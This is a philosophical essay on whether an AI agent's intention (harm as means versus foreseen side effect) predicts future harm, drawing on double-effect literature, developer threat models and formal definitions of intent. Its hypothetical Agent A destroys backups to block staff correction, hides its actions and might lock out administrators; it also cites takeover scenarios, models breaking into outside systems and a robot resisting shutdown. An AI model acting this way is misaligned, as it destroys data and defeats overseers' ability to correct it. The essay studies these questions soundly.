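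The legal philosopher R. A. Duff uses a related test of intention, asking whether the person would have failed if the result had not occurred. Duff's chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* applies this test to someone who foresees a death without intending it. If nobody dies, that person has not failed. The test matters for prediction because people who fail at something often try again.

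Thomas Nagel describes the same pattern in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), but draws a moral conclusion from it. In his example, you have had a car accident on a deserted road and your passengers are badly hurt. You find a house with a car, but the old woman who lives there is terrified of you and locks herself in the bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her grandchild's arm outside the door. You would be aiming at the child's pain, so if you twisted gently and the child hardly cried, you would have a reason to twist harder.

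By contrast, if you drive an injured passenger to hospital over a rough road, you know the bumps will hurt him, but a smooth stretch gives you no reason to look for more bumps. Nagel thinks it is especially wrong to let harm guide our actions as it guides the arm-twister's, because the badness of a harm should lead us to avoid or reduce it. Thomson and Scanlon could reject this moral claim and still accept his description of how the arm-twister would behave.

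Harm that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at also helps predict what it will do next. In his 2000 paper with Dancy, Scanlon points out that someone who knowingly causes a result has at least not treated it as a conclusive reason against acting, unless they are being irrational. Agent B knew that it would destroy the company's only backups and went ahead to get an empty volume. We should expect it to accept similar losses for similar benefits, and it may be equally willing to delete logs or another team's unfinished work.

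### What the two agents would do next

Suppose both agents have erased the volume and then learn that a copy of the backups survives at another site. Agent A erased the originals so that staff could not undo the change. The copy would let them undo it, so A has a reason to look for a way to delete the copy. Agent B already has the empty volume it needed, so it has no reason to do anything about the copy.

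The same difference appears in McMahan's trolley case, where freeing the man on the side track would ruin the bystander's plan only if she needs his body to stop the trolley. McMahan uses the case to argue about what she is morally permitted to do, but it also suggests what a bystander in each position would be inclined to do.

Next, suppose that before either agent acts, someone offers it a spare empty volume. B can use it for the new database and leave the backups alone. The offer doesn't help A, which has already moved the records and needs no space. It would help A if the staff agreed to treat the new database as final, because the backups would then no longer threaten its work.

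B's response to the offer depends on how much it minds destroying the backups. Wołk discusses a variant of the bomber case by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in which the tactical bomber has no concern for civilians. Like Bratman's worried bomber, he does not intend their deaths. But the worried bomber would accept some inconvenience to avoid killing them and might look for another target unprompted, while the unconcerned one would change his plan only if the alternative suited him at least as well. Similarly, if B had to file a request and wait ten minutes for the spare volume, a concerned B would wait, but an indifferent B might erase the backups. We can't tell which B we have just from knowing that the loss is a side effect.

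The effect of blocking the harm depends on the method. If the company automatically copied everything to protected storage before allowing an erasure, B would still get its empty volume and continue with the task, and it might never notice the copying. A's plan would fail, so A would have a reason to attack the protected storage or revoke the staff's permission to restore from it.

If the company instead refused the erase command, it would block both agents. B would still need an empty volume, so it might look for a different one or try another command to erase the first. Someone who saw only repeated attempts to erase the first volume could easily mistake B for A. The prediction is only that B will not persist in destroying the backups, and B may be very persistent about getting space.

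In another migration, B will probably erase the backups if they are on the volume it wants and leave them alone otherwise. A has a reason to destroy them wherever they are, if someone could use them to reverse its work. If there are no backups, A may target something else that would allow a reversal, such as a transaction log or an administrator's account. But if nobody could reverse the change even with the backups, A has no reason to destroy them and may do less damage than B.

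These forecasts suggest that A is more likely than B to escalate within a single task. A has a reason to keep going until no copy is left and to move on to more serious measures, such as locking out administrators. It also has a reason to hide what it has done, because staff can sometimes recover deleted files if they act quickly. B does not need secrecy to keep its empty volume, although it might still hide the loss if it expected someone to stop the task.

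### Persistence and total harm

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to erase the backups has a probability of 0.3 of leaving a copy somewhere, and that the attempts are independent. If A checks for copies and makes up to three attempts, the backups survive only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A's persistence therefore raises the probability that the backups are destroyed from 0.7 to 0.973.

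B erases the volume once and carries on whether or not a copy survives elsewhere. It destroys the backups with probability 0.7. If the company offers a spare empty volume and B uses it, that probability falls to 0 for B but stays at 0.973 for A.

A's persistence makes only a moderate difference here because the first attempt usually succeeds. It would matter more if attempts usually failed. If *q* is the probability that an attempt leaves a copy, B destroys the backups with probability 1 − *q* and A with probability 1 − *q*³. A is therefore 1 + *q* + *q*² times as likely as B to destroy them, which is always less than three times.

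| Probability that an attempt leaves a copy | A destroys the backups | B destroys the backups | A's probability divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.973 | 0.7 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.784 | 0.4 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.271 | 0.1 | 2.71 |

An agent's intention is a better predictor of the risk to a well-protected system, where one careless command is unlikely to destroy everything, than of the risk to a fragile one.

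The table could overstate or understate the difference between A and B, because attempts may not be independent. If a copy survives because of a lock that A cannot break, trying again achieves nothing, and A is no more dangerous than B. If A learns from each failure, its later attempts may be more likely to succeed than its first, and the table understates the difference.

Now suppose B gets 100 jobs, backups are in its way in 5 of them, and no spare volume is available. B destroys a set of backups in each of those 5 jobs with probability 0.7, so its expected loss is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 sets, more than three times the expected loss from A's single job. Even two such jobs would be enough for B's expected loss (1.4) to exceed A's.

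This comparison gives B many more opportunities than A. If A also had 100 jobs and a reason to destroy the backups in all of them, its expected number of losses would be 97.3. If it had a reason in only 3 of them, the number would be about 2.9, still less than B's. The total depends on how often each agent has a reason to cause harm, as well as on how hard it tries. A tries to destroy backups only when they would let someone reverse its work, but almost anything valuable could get in the way of an agent that is indifferent to what it destroys.

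To judge which agent would cause more harm overall, an operator would have to consider the agents' jobs as well as the agents themselves. In a related case from McMahan, we can either stop 100 people from being maliciously pushed over a cliff or stop 101 others from accidentally stumbling off one. He thinks we ought to prevent the 101 accidental deaths, but he assumes that the murderer would afterwards be confined and could do no more harm. Otherwise, the murderer's intention would give us a further reason to stop him, because he might kill again. That reason would be much weaker for an AI agent that its operators were about to shut down permanently.

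### Limits of the prediction

Someone who does harm as a means has no reason to continue if an easier way to reach the end becomes available. The man in Nagel's example has no reason to twist the child's arm once he finds the car keys on a hook. Agent A would have no reason to destroy the backups if the staff permanently accepted the new database. An agent that wanted the backups gone for no further purpose would keep destroying them even then, until it could find none left.

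Harm intended as an end predicts further harm better than harm intended as a means. This fits a view Markoč attributes to Jonathan Bennett, that intending harm as an end is often enough to show bad character but intending it as a means is not. Bennett was discussing moral assessment, and his claim does not show that intending harm as a means has no predictive value. A hired killer may have nothing against his victims, but he is still dangerous while people are willing to pay him. To predict what he will do, we need to know about his other sources of income as well as his willingness to kill.

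An easier means may also be harmful. If A could revoke the staff's permission to restore old data more easily than it could delete every backup, it might do that instead. A prediction that A would keep deleting backups would then be wrong, but that wouldn't show that A had become safe. Bratman's account supports predictions about what an agent will try to achieve, but often not about how it will do so.

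Even if we correctly identify what an agent intends as a means, the agent may not keep intending it. Scanlon's example involves a good act. A woman rescues a man she hates because she wants to keep his money out of her rival's campaign. She does intend to save him, but her reason lasts only until the election, and after that she might let him drown.

Agent A's reason may be just as specific to this job, since the case as described says only that its goal is to have one database left alone. It might have that goal because of an unusual instruction, such as a warning that any reversal would count as a failed migration, and might never act this way without it. Or it might have a general tendency to stop people from correcting its work. A single erasure fits both explanations, but they support very different predictions about the next 100 jobs. Training experiments and studies of human reoffending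 offer some evidence about how far motives carry over between situations.

People also abandon their intentions. Markoč discusses Scanlon's example of a man who must get up early to buy poison to kill his wife. Scanlon thinks it is permissible for him to get up, because he could still drop his plan. The philosopher Victor Tadros describes a husband who lies about a business trip because he plans to have an affair, but who expects that he will probably change his mind and organise a surprise party for his wife instead. Markoč replies that the husband can't plan to do something he expects not to do, and can at best hope to do it. If that is right, people who intend to do something normally have some confidence that they will do it. But they can be wrong about themselves, so their intentions are still only a probable guide to what they will do.

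The predictions also risk being true by definition, because on Bratman's account persistence is part of intending something. If Agent A found a surviving copy and ignored it, a defender of the account could say that A had never intended to destroy the backups. No behaviour would then count against the claim that intention predicts persistence. To make a real prediction, an observer would have to decide what A intended from evidence available at the time of the first erasure, before seeing what A did about the copy. Formal tests of intention are meant to provide that evidence for AI systems.

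## The case that the distinction serves only blame

People whose job is to limit damage may doubt that working out what an agent intended is worth the effort. They want to know how much an agent could destroy and how likely it is to do so. The company loses the same backups whether Agent A or Agent B erases them. On this view, the difference between the two agents matters only afterwards, when someone has to decide whom to blame.

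Sceptics of this kind can accept that A would look for a surviving copy and B would not. They argue that people who assess AI risks have largely done without the distinction, and for good reasons.

### Extinction as a side effect

The best-known argument that AI could be catastrophic does not assume that the AI wants to hurt anyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became far more capable than people, it would have a reason to turn everything it could reach into paperclips or equipment for making them. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "infrastructure profusion" and treats the loss of humanity's future as a side effect.

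Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI with almost any goals would kill everyone. Waste heat from its factories and power plants could make the Earth too hot to live on. The AI could take the land, energy and raw materials that people need. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

If an AI's waste heat killed people, their deaths would be a side effect, whereas if the AI killed them to prevent a rival, their deaths would be a means. The case would be harder to classify if the AI used people's bodies as raw material, because using their bodies is hard to separate from killing them. But a government deciding whether to allow such a system would have the same reason to refuse in all three cases.

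An evaluator who looked only for hostile motives would also miss much of the danger. An AI would kill people as a means only if their deaths would help its plans, but it could kill them as a side effect of building almost anything on a large enough scale.

This is a good argument against treating intended harm as the only kind that counts. It is a weaker argument for ignoring intentions, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all start from what the AI is trying to achieve and work out what it would do. People would presumably notice the planet getting hotter and try to shut down the power plants. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disable those people first, so deaths that would have been a side effect could become a means. To predict how the AI would respond to resistance, we would need to know what it was trying to protect.

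### Where developers draw the line

The threat model in Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* does not separate means from side effects, because it covers added risk whether or not the AI intended it. It includes actions that go against Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and other actions that should be self-evidently undesirable. It excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse by people.

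Agents A and B both fall within this scope, since any agent should know not to destroy a company's only backups. The threat model also covers some harms that the agent did not foresee. If an agent uses a colleague's password, knowing that it should not, and exposes a security hole it had not considered, the added risk would still count, because Anthropic requires only that the action itself be misaligned.

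Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) drew the boundary differently from the April wording. It covered models that pursue dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, and models that make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes are high. B fits awkwardly into that list, because it has no dangerous goal and its choice is hardly an innocent mistake. The April wording clearly includes B but no longer covers innocent mistakes.

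Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) draw a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define misalignment as an AI system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent. If the system does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm, they call the result a mistake. In their example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

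They use "knowingly" much more loosely than criminal lawyers do. On their definition, a system knows about a harm if the harm has an *intrinsic reason*, a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* is a factor in the surroundings that the system has no information about. If an AI jokes about death because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke counts as a mistake.

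This definition covers cases where it would be far-fetched to speak of an intention to harm, such as a lending system that rejects more applicants from minority groups because part of the model responds to their protected status, or an assistant that changes its opinion of an argument to match the user's. Shah and colleagues even include a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. An agent that erased the backups because it sincerely thought companies were better off without them would therefore count as misaligned. So might an agent that reported the volume as empty, if a probe showed that it had registered the backups.

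Both companies group harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and separate both from honest mistakes. DeepMind does this because Shah and colleagues classify risks by what would reduce them. Better training might change the choices of an agent that knowingly causes harm, while an agent that doesn't know about the harm needs better information or more ability. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on actions, gradual deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, so they leave mistakes out of the paper's scope. Testing is less reliable against an agent that knows what it is doing, because the agent may behave well during the test.

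Leaving out honest mistakes means missing some risks. In his review of Anthropic's August report, thezvi relays Soares's point that an AI that is not itself misaligned may still produce misaligned systems if it is sloppy when it starts other agents or trains a new model. Someone who cared only about the amount of harm would have no reason to leave out such sloppiness.

Sceptics therefore cannot defend the developers' line just by saying that the size of a harm does not depend on the agent's state of mind. An accident can destroy as many backups as a deliberate act. DeepMind's scheme includes knowledge because it affects which remedies work, and the distinction between means and side effects would belong there too if it also affected which remedies work. Shah and colleagues come close to suggesting that it does when they describe the misaligned AI as an adversary. The word suits Agent A, which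 works against its own staff, better than Agent B or a biased lending system.

### Skill and access can outweigh motive

In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every dimension it can measure. The company also thinks the model probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before. To explain how both can be true, it compares two mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but the seasoned guide's clients may be in greater danger overall because they attempt harder climbs and go to more dangerous places.

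Suppose the novice makes a serious error on 2% of climbs, but climbs only gentle slopes, where one such error in 100 is fatal. That is 2 deaths in 10,000 climbs. The seasoned guide makes a serious error on 0.5% of climbs, but climbs cliffs, where one such error in 10 is fatal. That is 5 deaths in 10,000 climbs, two and a half times as many as the novice causes, from a quarter as many errors.

Anthropic thinks greater capability raises the risk from its models in much the same way. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad motive or badly misunderstands a request. It often chooses methods that users find harder to follow. It is also more useful when it works alone with wide access, so people are tempted to watch it less closely. Anthropic therefore advised outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

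Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This supports the sceptics, because isolation protects outside systems whatever a model's motives are. But the incidents would also not have occurred if the models had respected the limits on what they were allowed to attack. Access and motive were both necessary, so the company could choose which to work on, and access is often easier to control.

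The comparison between the guides is also about care rather than means and side effects, because both want their clients to come home. A guide who had insured the clients' lives and planned to collect the money would be more dangerous than either on the same mountain. Anthropic's August report allows for this effect of intention. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company tries to estimate the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would fail to stop. Intention is not a separate quantity in that estimate, but it could still affect how likely the harm is.

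### Penalising the effects themselves

Some researchers tried to make agents avoid side effects without examining motives. They designed *impact measures*, which are penalties for how much an agent changes the world. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 to penalise an AI for the differences between the world in which it is switched on and the world in which it never was. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

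Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020) measured the change in what the agent could still achieve. In a slightly simplified form, their agent tries to maximise

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve the *i*th of *n* other goals. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If one of the other goals were to restore the old records, erasing the only backups would reduce Qᵢ for that goal to zero. Agents A and B would pay the same penalty.

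These methods depend heavily on what the designers compare the agent's actions with. In one of Krakovna's examples, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Turner's version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But a penalty on change still cannot distinguish the changes the designers want from those they don't. The designers have to supply that information, so the penalty depends on their intentions, though not on the agent's.

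Impact measures worked in small simulated worlds, and Turner and colleagues later used them to reduce side effects in a more complex game. Impact measures have not become a standard way to train the language models behind today's agents. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for an agent halfway through moving a database, and it is hard to calculate how each command affects a wide range of other goals. Turner later studied why so many goals give an agent a reason to seek power. Krakovna and Turner both contributed to the DeepMind paper, whose main defences against misalignment are better oversight, robust training, monitoring and access control.

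### What blame needs intention for

Blame is harder to separate from the agent's reasons. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) argues that blame responds to an action's *meaning*, not its permissibility. An action's meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for those reasons. Lillehammer illustrates the difference with a mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal because he feels like showing off. Paying is permissible, and the restaurant owner gets the money he is owed, but the mafioso has shown him no respect.

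On Scanlon's account, to judge someone blameworthy is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others. To blame them is also to change our own attitudes in response. For example, someone who learns that a friend has deceived them might keep up the relationship only for mutual convenience. They need not feel angry or want to punish anyone. This kind of blame does not depend on whether the friend could have acted differently, so it does not require solving the problem of free will.

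Someone who blamed Agents A and B in this way would have to know why each erased the backups. A was trying to prevent the staff from reversing its work, while B treated the staff's only backups as less important than an empty volume. The staff could object to both attitudes, and it is not obvious which is worse.

Criminal lawyers also examine the defendant's state of mind, but for some of the gravest crimes they do not insist on the difference between means and side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. An aircraft owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He is not trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

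Lawyers say he has *direct intent* towards the results he is trying to bring about and *oblique intent* towards the deaths. If murder required direct intent, he could defend himself by saying he wanted only the money. English judges therefore tell juries, following *R v Woollin*, that they may find the necessary intention if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated this.

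Ashton turns this into a formal test that could apply to AI systems. An agent obliquely intends a result that is not among its directly intended results if at least one of these conditions holds, where C is a threshold between 0 and 1:

- P(result, given the action) > C
- P(result, given the action and the agent's success in what it intended) > C

The condition about success covers unreliable plans. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the passengers' deaths are far from virtually certain. The owner can collect the insurance only if the bomb explodes, and if it explodes everyone dies. The deaths are therefore certain if his plan succeeds, so he obliquely intends them.

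Unlike the formal accounts of direct intent that Ashton builds on, this test does not refer to how much the agent values each outcome. Ashton suggests this might make it easier to apply. A court would still have to establish what the agent expected to happen and, for unreliable plans, what the agent was trying to achieve.

Agent B is certain that the backups will be lost, so it obliquely intends the loss that A directly intends. If the rule for murder applied to destroying data, a court could convict both. In this case, even legal blame depends mainly on what the agent knew. Those who say the distinction serves only blame may therefore overstate how much it matters to blame.

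### Judging the people behind the agent

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would decide liability without considering the agent's state of mind. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so if liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by using a program to do what a person would otherwise have done.

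They propose two remedies that courts already use elsewhere. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever anyone intended. A claimant in an AI case would then have to show only that these people had acted unreasonably, even where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human defendant.

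This is stricter than the rule for people acting on their own, whom the law treats more leniently to protect their freedom to speak, according to Ayres and Balkin. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this requirement, people might keep quiet about matters of public importance for fear of making a mistake. AI programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the same protection.

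Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with malice when it is asked to list a man's crimes and invents several. They compare the model to a defectively designed product, not to a careless journalist. In their view, a court should ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the model and filtering its output. A person who wrote a prompt to produce defamatory claims about a public figure, and then published them, would still be acting with malice.

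Ayres and Balkin's argument is weaker when applied to the people who build and use AI, because the threat of a lawsuit can deter them from useful work even if it cannot deter a program. They reply, in effect, that a negligence standard is flexible enough to leave room for useful innovation.

A court that followed this proposal would treat Agents A and B alike. It would presume that both had intended the loss, then ask whether the company had been reasonable to give an agent permission to erase its only backups. But what is reasonable depends on which risks people can foresee. If engineers had learned from an earlier job that A destroyed backups to prevent anyone from reversing its work, a reasonable company would expect it to destroy other copies too. A's intention would then be evidence of a danger the company should have guarded against, though it would not make the company liable by itself.

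Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to attribute intentions to AI. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. On Bratman's account, we would also expect persistence from an agent that intends a result, so some of the same evidence could support both a legal judgement and a prediction.

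### Whether blame already includes prediction

Sceptics who say that the distinction serves only blame may be conceding that it also helps predict harm. On Scanlon's account, blaming people can involve trusting them less. If a colleague reads your private messages, you might stop leaving your phone on the desk, partly because you expect them to do it again. If an agent's intention is relevant to blame because it affects how far we should trust the agent, it seems to be relevant to prediction too.

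The reply works only if trust is partly a forecast, but some of the trust people withdraw when they blame someone isn't a forecast. If you learned that a friend who has died had lied to you for years, you could reasonably think of the friendship differently, although there would be nothing left to predict. Two people in a relationship of mutual convenience may also predict each other very well without the goodwill friends have.

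It is less clear whether the reply applies to an AI that nobody resents. Scanlon's account requires neither resentment nor free will, so it should apply to AI more easily than an account based on anger. But it requires attitudes that can damage a relationship, and a company that uses a coding agent for an afternoon probably has no goodwill towards it to withdraw. The company can revoke the agent's permission to erase volumes, but it would do the same with a faulty script without blaming the script.

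Without the goodwill, we still have to decide how far to rely on the agent, and that depends on what it is likely to do. The sceptics can no longer dismiss intention as a matter for blame, because in this case there may be no blame. They need to show that knowing the intention would not help predict what the agent will do. Their opponents cannot settle the question by defining blame to include revised trust, because it would not follow that an agent deserves less trust for causing harm as a means than for knowingly accepting it as a side effect.

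The company might instead trust A and B less in different respects. It should stop relying on A to let staff correct its work, and stop relying on B to leave valuable things alone when they are in its way. The company could not use the lines that Anthropic and DeepMind draw to decide which of these adjustments to make, because both agents fall on the same side of them.

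## Whether an AI's intention can be identified

A company that wanted to trust Agents A and B less in different respects would first have to know which agent was which, and the logs show the same command for both. The company could wait until a surviving copy of the backups was found and see whether the agent tried to destroy it, but by then it might have lost that copy too. Any conclusion it drew this way would also come too late to count as a prediction.

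A useful test therefore has to work between the first erasure and the next. Most proposed tests depend on what the agent would have done if the facts about the harm had been different.

### Removing the harm and guaranteeing it

This *counterfactual test* has two forms. We can ask whether the agent would have acted the same way if its action had not caused the harm, or whether it would have done so if the harm had been certain to happen anyway.

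If a protected copy of the backups existed, erasing the volume would do no harm. B would still erase it to get the space, but A would not.

Suppose a fault is about to scramble the backups beyond repair but leave the useless files on the volume, so the harm is guaranteed. A now has nothing to gain from erasing the files, but B still needs an empty volume, so it erases them.

The test works only if the useless files still take up space. If the fault deleted them, B would already have its empty volume and would stop too, and a careless tester might conclude that B had wanted the backups gone. The tester has to change the harm without changing anything else the agent might care about, which is much easier in a thought experiment than on a real computer.

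Both forms can fail when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. He wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Applied to each death separately, the test implies that he intends to kill neither. Similarly, an agent that wanted both the space and the destruction of the backups would look just like B.

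### Formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this problem by testing groups of outcomes. They assume that an agent assigns probabilities to different accounts of what causes what, assigns a utility to each way things could turn out, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, EU. In condensed notation, an agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to some group O for which

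EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with O fixed as *a* would leave it)

The maximum is over a set of alternative actions *a*′. The inequality means that if the outcomes in O were going to be as they are under *a* whichever action was taken, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*. O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group of outcomes within it satisfies the inequality. For Louis, O contains both deaths. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, O would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

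What an agent intends can depend on which alternatives we include. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to get the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on the law to list what an agent needs before it can intend anything. The agent must be able to choose between actions, predict their results using its own model of the world, make plans and prefer some states of the world to others. Ashton also says that a definition of intent should count a result as intended only if the agent could foresee it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill. The definition should not require success, and it should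 treat an agent that intends an end as also intending any intermediate results that the end requires.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent is broader than the courts' usual idea of purpose. An agent directly intends a result it foresees if it aims at the result, or if it could have done something it thought less likely to cause the result. B could have left the volume alone, so on this definition it directly intends to destroy the backups. Ashton defends the second condition with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. A court would infer the aim from the choice. The second condition does not distinguish A from B, though it may suit a court, or a designer who wants an agent to avoid every kind of foreseeable harm.

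Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In their definition, an agent follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions given what it observes. The agent intentionally causes a group of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W]

and no smaller Y or W would do. E is the expected value, ΣU is the agent's total utility, and a *setting* is one way that chance events outside the agent's control could turn out.

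Ward and colleagues include settings in their definition to correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Suppose a recommendation program does well when people keep watching, and best of all when they fall asleep with the app open, but it cannot influence whether they fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep, because that is its best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends people to watch in the cases where it hooks them with addictive videos, and not in those where they fall asleep.

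### The definition applied to Agents A and B

Suppose Agent A gains 10 units of utility if the backups are lost. Agent B gains 10 if the volume is empty but loses 3 if the backups are lost. The effort of erasing the volume lowers either agent's utility by 1. Emptying the volume always destroys the backups, but a fault could destroy them without freeing any space.

| Agent | Erases the volume | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, but the backups will be lost anyway | Leaves it alone, but the volume will be emptied anyway |
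|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

An agent intends a result if guaranteeing that result would make leaving the volume alone at least as good as erasing it. A intends to lose the backups, because if their loss were guaranteed, leaving the volume alone would score 10, compared with 9 for erasing it. A also intends to empty the volume, as its way of destroying the backups. B intends to empty the volume, because if an empty volume were guaranteed, leaving it alone would score 7, compared with 6 for erasing it. B does not intend to lose the backups, because if only their loss were guaranteed, leaving the volume alone would score −3. Guaranteeing both results would also meet the test for B, but an empty volume is enough on its own, so the rule about minimal groups excludes the loss.

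B would be classified the same way whether it did not mind the loss at all or minded it by 8 units. If it minded by more than 9 units, it would not erase the volume. The classification therefore does not show how readily B would accept other losses.

Ward and colleagues use their definition to connect intention with *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it reach other goals. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. For A, the chain runs from erasing the volume to losing the backups to keeping the new database. Earlier researchers had found the same condition for when an agent could benefit from controlling something on the way to its goal. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetching coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It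 intends both to stay on and to get coffee beans because each helps it fetch the coffee.

Such a chain is necessary but not sufficient. The loss of the backups also affects B's utility, because B minds it, but B would be better off without the loss.

### Testing behaviour

Observers can't read a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, an observer guarantees that outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test gives the same answers as the original definition if the agent always chooses the best available policy and switches only when it gains by switching. Language models meet these conditions only roughly.

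A test of the method used OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 had been trying to get the user medical attention.

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

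An operator could make the same mistake with Agent B. A message that the backups are about to become useless also draws attention to them. If Agent B then became more cautious and left the volume alone, the operator might take it for Agent A.

### The problem of closeness

The table assumes that Agent A values the loss of the backups. But A erases them so that the staff cannot undo its change, and for that it needs only that nobody restores the old records. If the staff wrongly believed the backups were gone and never checked, A's change would be just as safe from being undone. Someone could therefore argue that A intends to prevent restoration and that the loss of the data is a side effect.

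Jonathan Bennett made the same argument about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. If Bennett is right, the terror bomber does not intend to kill anyone, and double effect cannot distinguish him from the tactical bomber.

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, replies that the bomber still needs some way to make the civilians look dead. The bomber could have tried holograms, but he chose to kill them, so killing them is his means of making them look dead. The same reply works for A. It could have lied to the staff or revoked their permissions, but it chose to prevent restoration by destroying the data.

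The philosopher Mark Johnston devised a case that avoids this reply. The enemy's leaders are in a fortress, where their screens show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. They will surrender if they see the explosions. The attackers know that the bombs will kill civilians, but the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender. Similarly, suppose the staff will stop trying to restore anything once their console shows that an erase command has run. An agent might run the command only to change what the console shows, and destroying the backups would not help it.

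Delaney rejects stipulating that anyone who makes people appear dead, knowing that this will kill them, counts as intending their deaths. He thinks this changes the ordinary concept of intention to get the verdict that defenders of double effect want. He prefers an idea from Philippa Foot and Wilfrid Sellars, that some results are too closely linked for a rational person to intend one without the other. For example, if trapped safe-crackers decide to dismember a man who is blocking their air supply, they can hardly say that they do not intend to kill him. Delaney admits that nobody has defined this closeness precisely.

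Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty. In Thomson's *Loop* case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get different answers depending on how they describe the collision. The bystander intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, but she intends the death if one variable covers both. They think the single variable is appropriate if she cannot imagine the collision without the death, but someone still has to decide whether she can.

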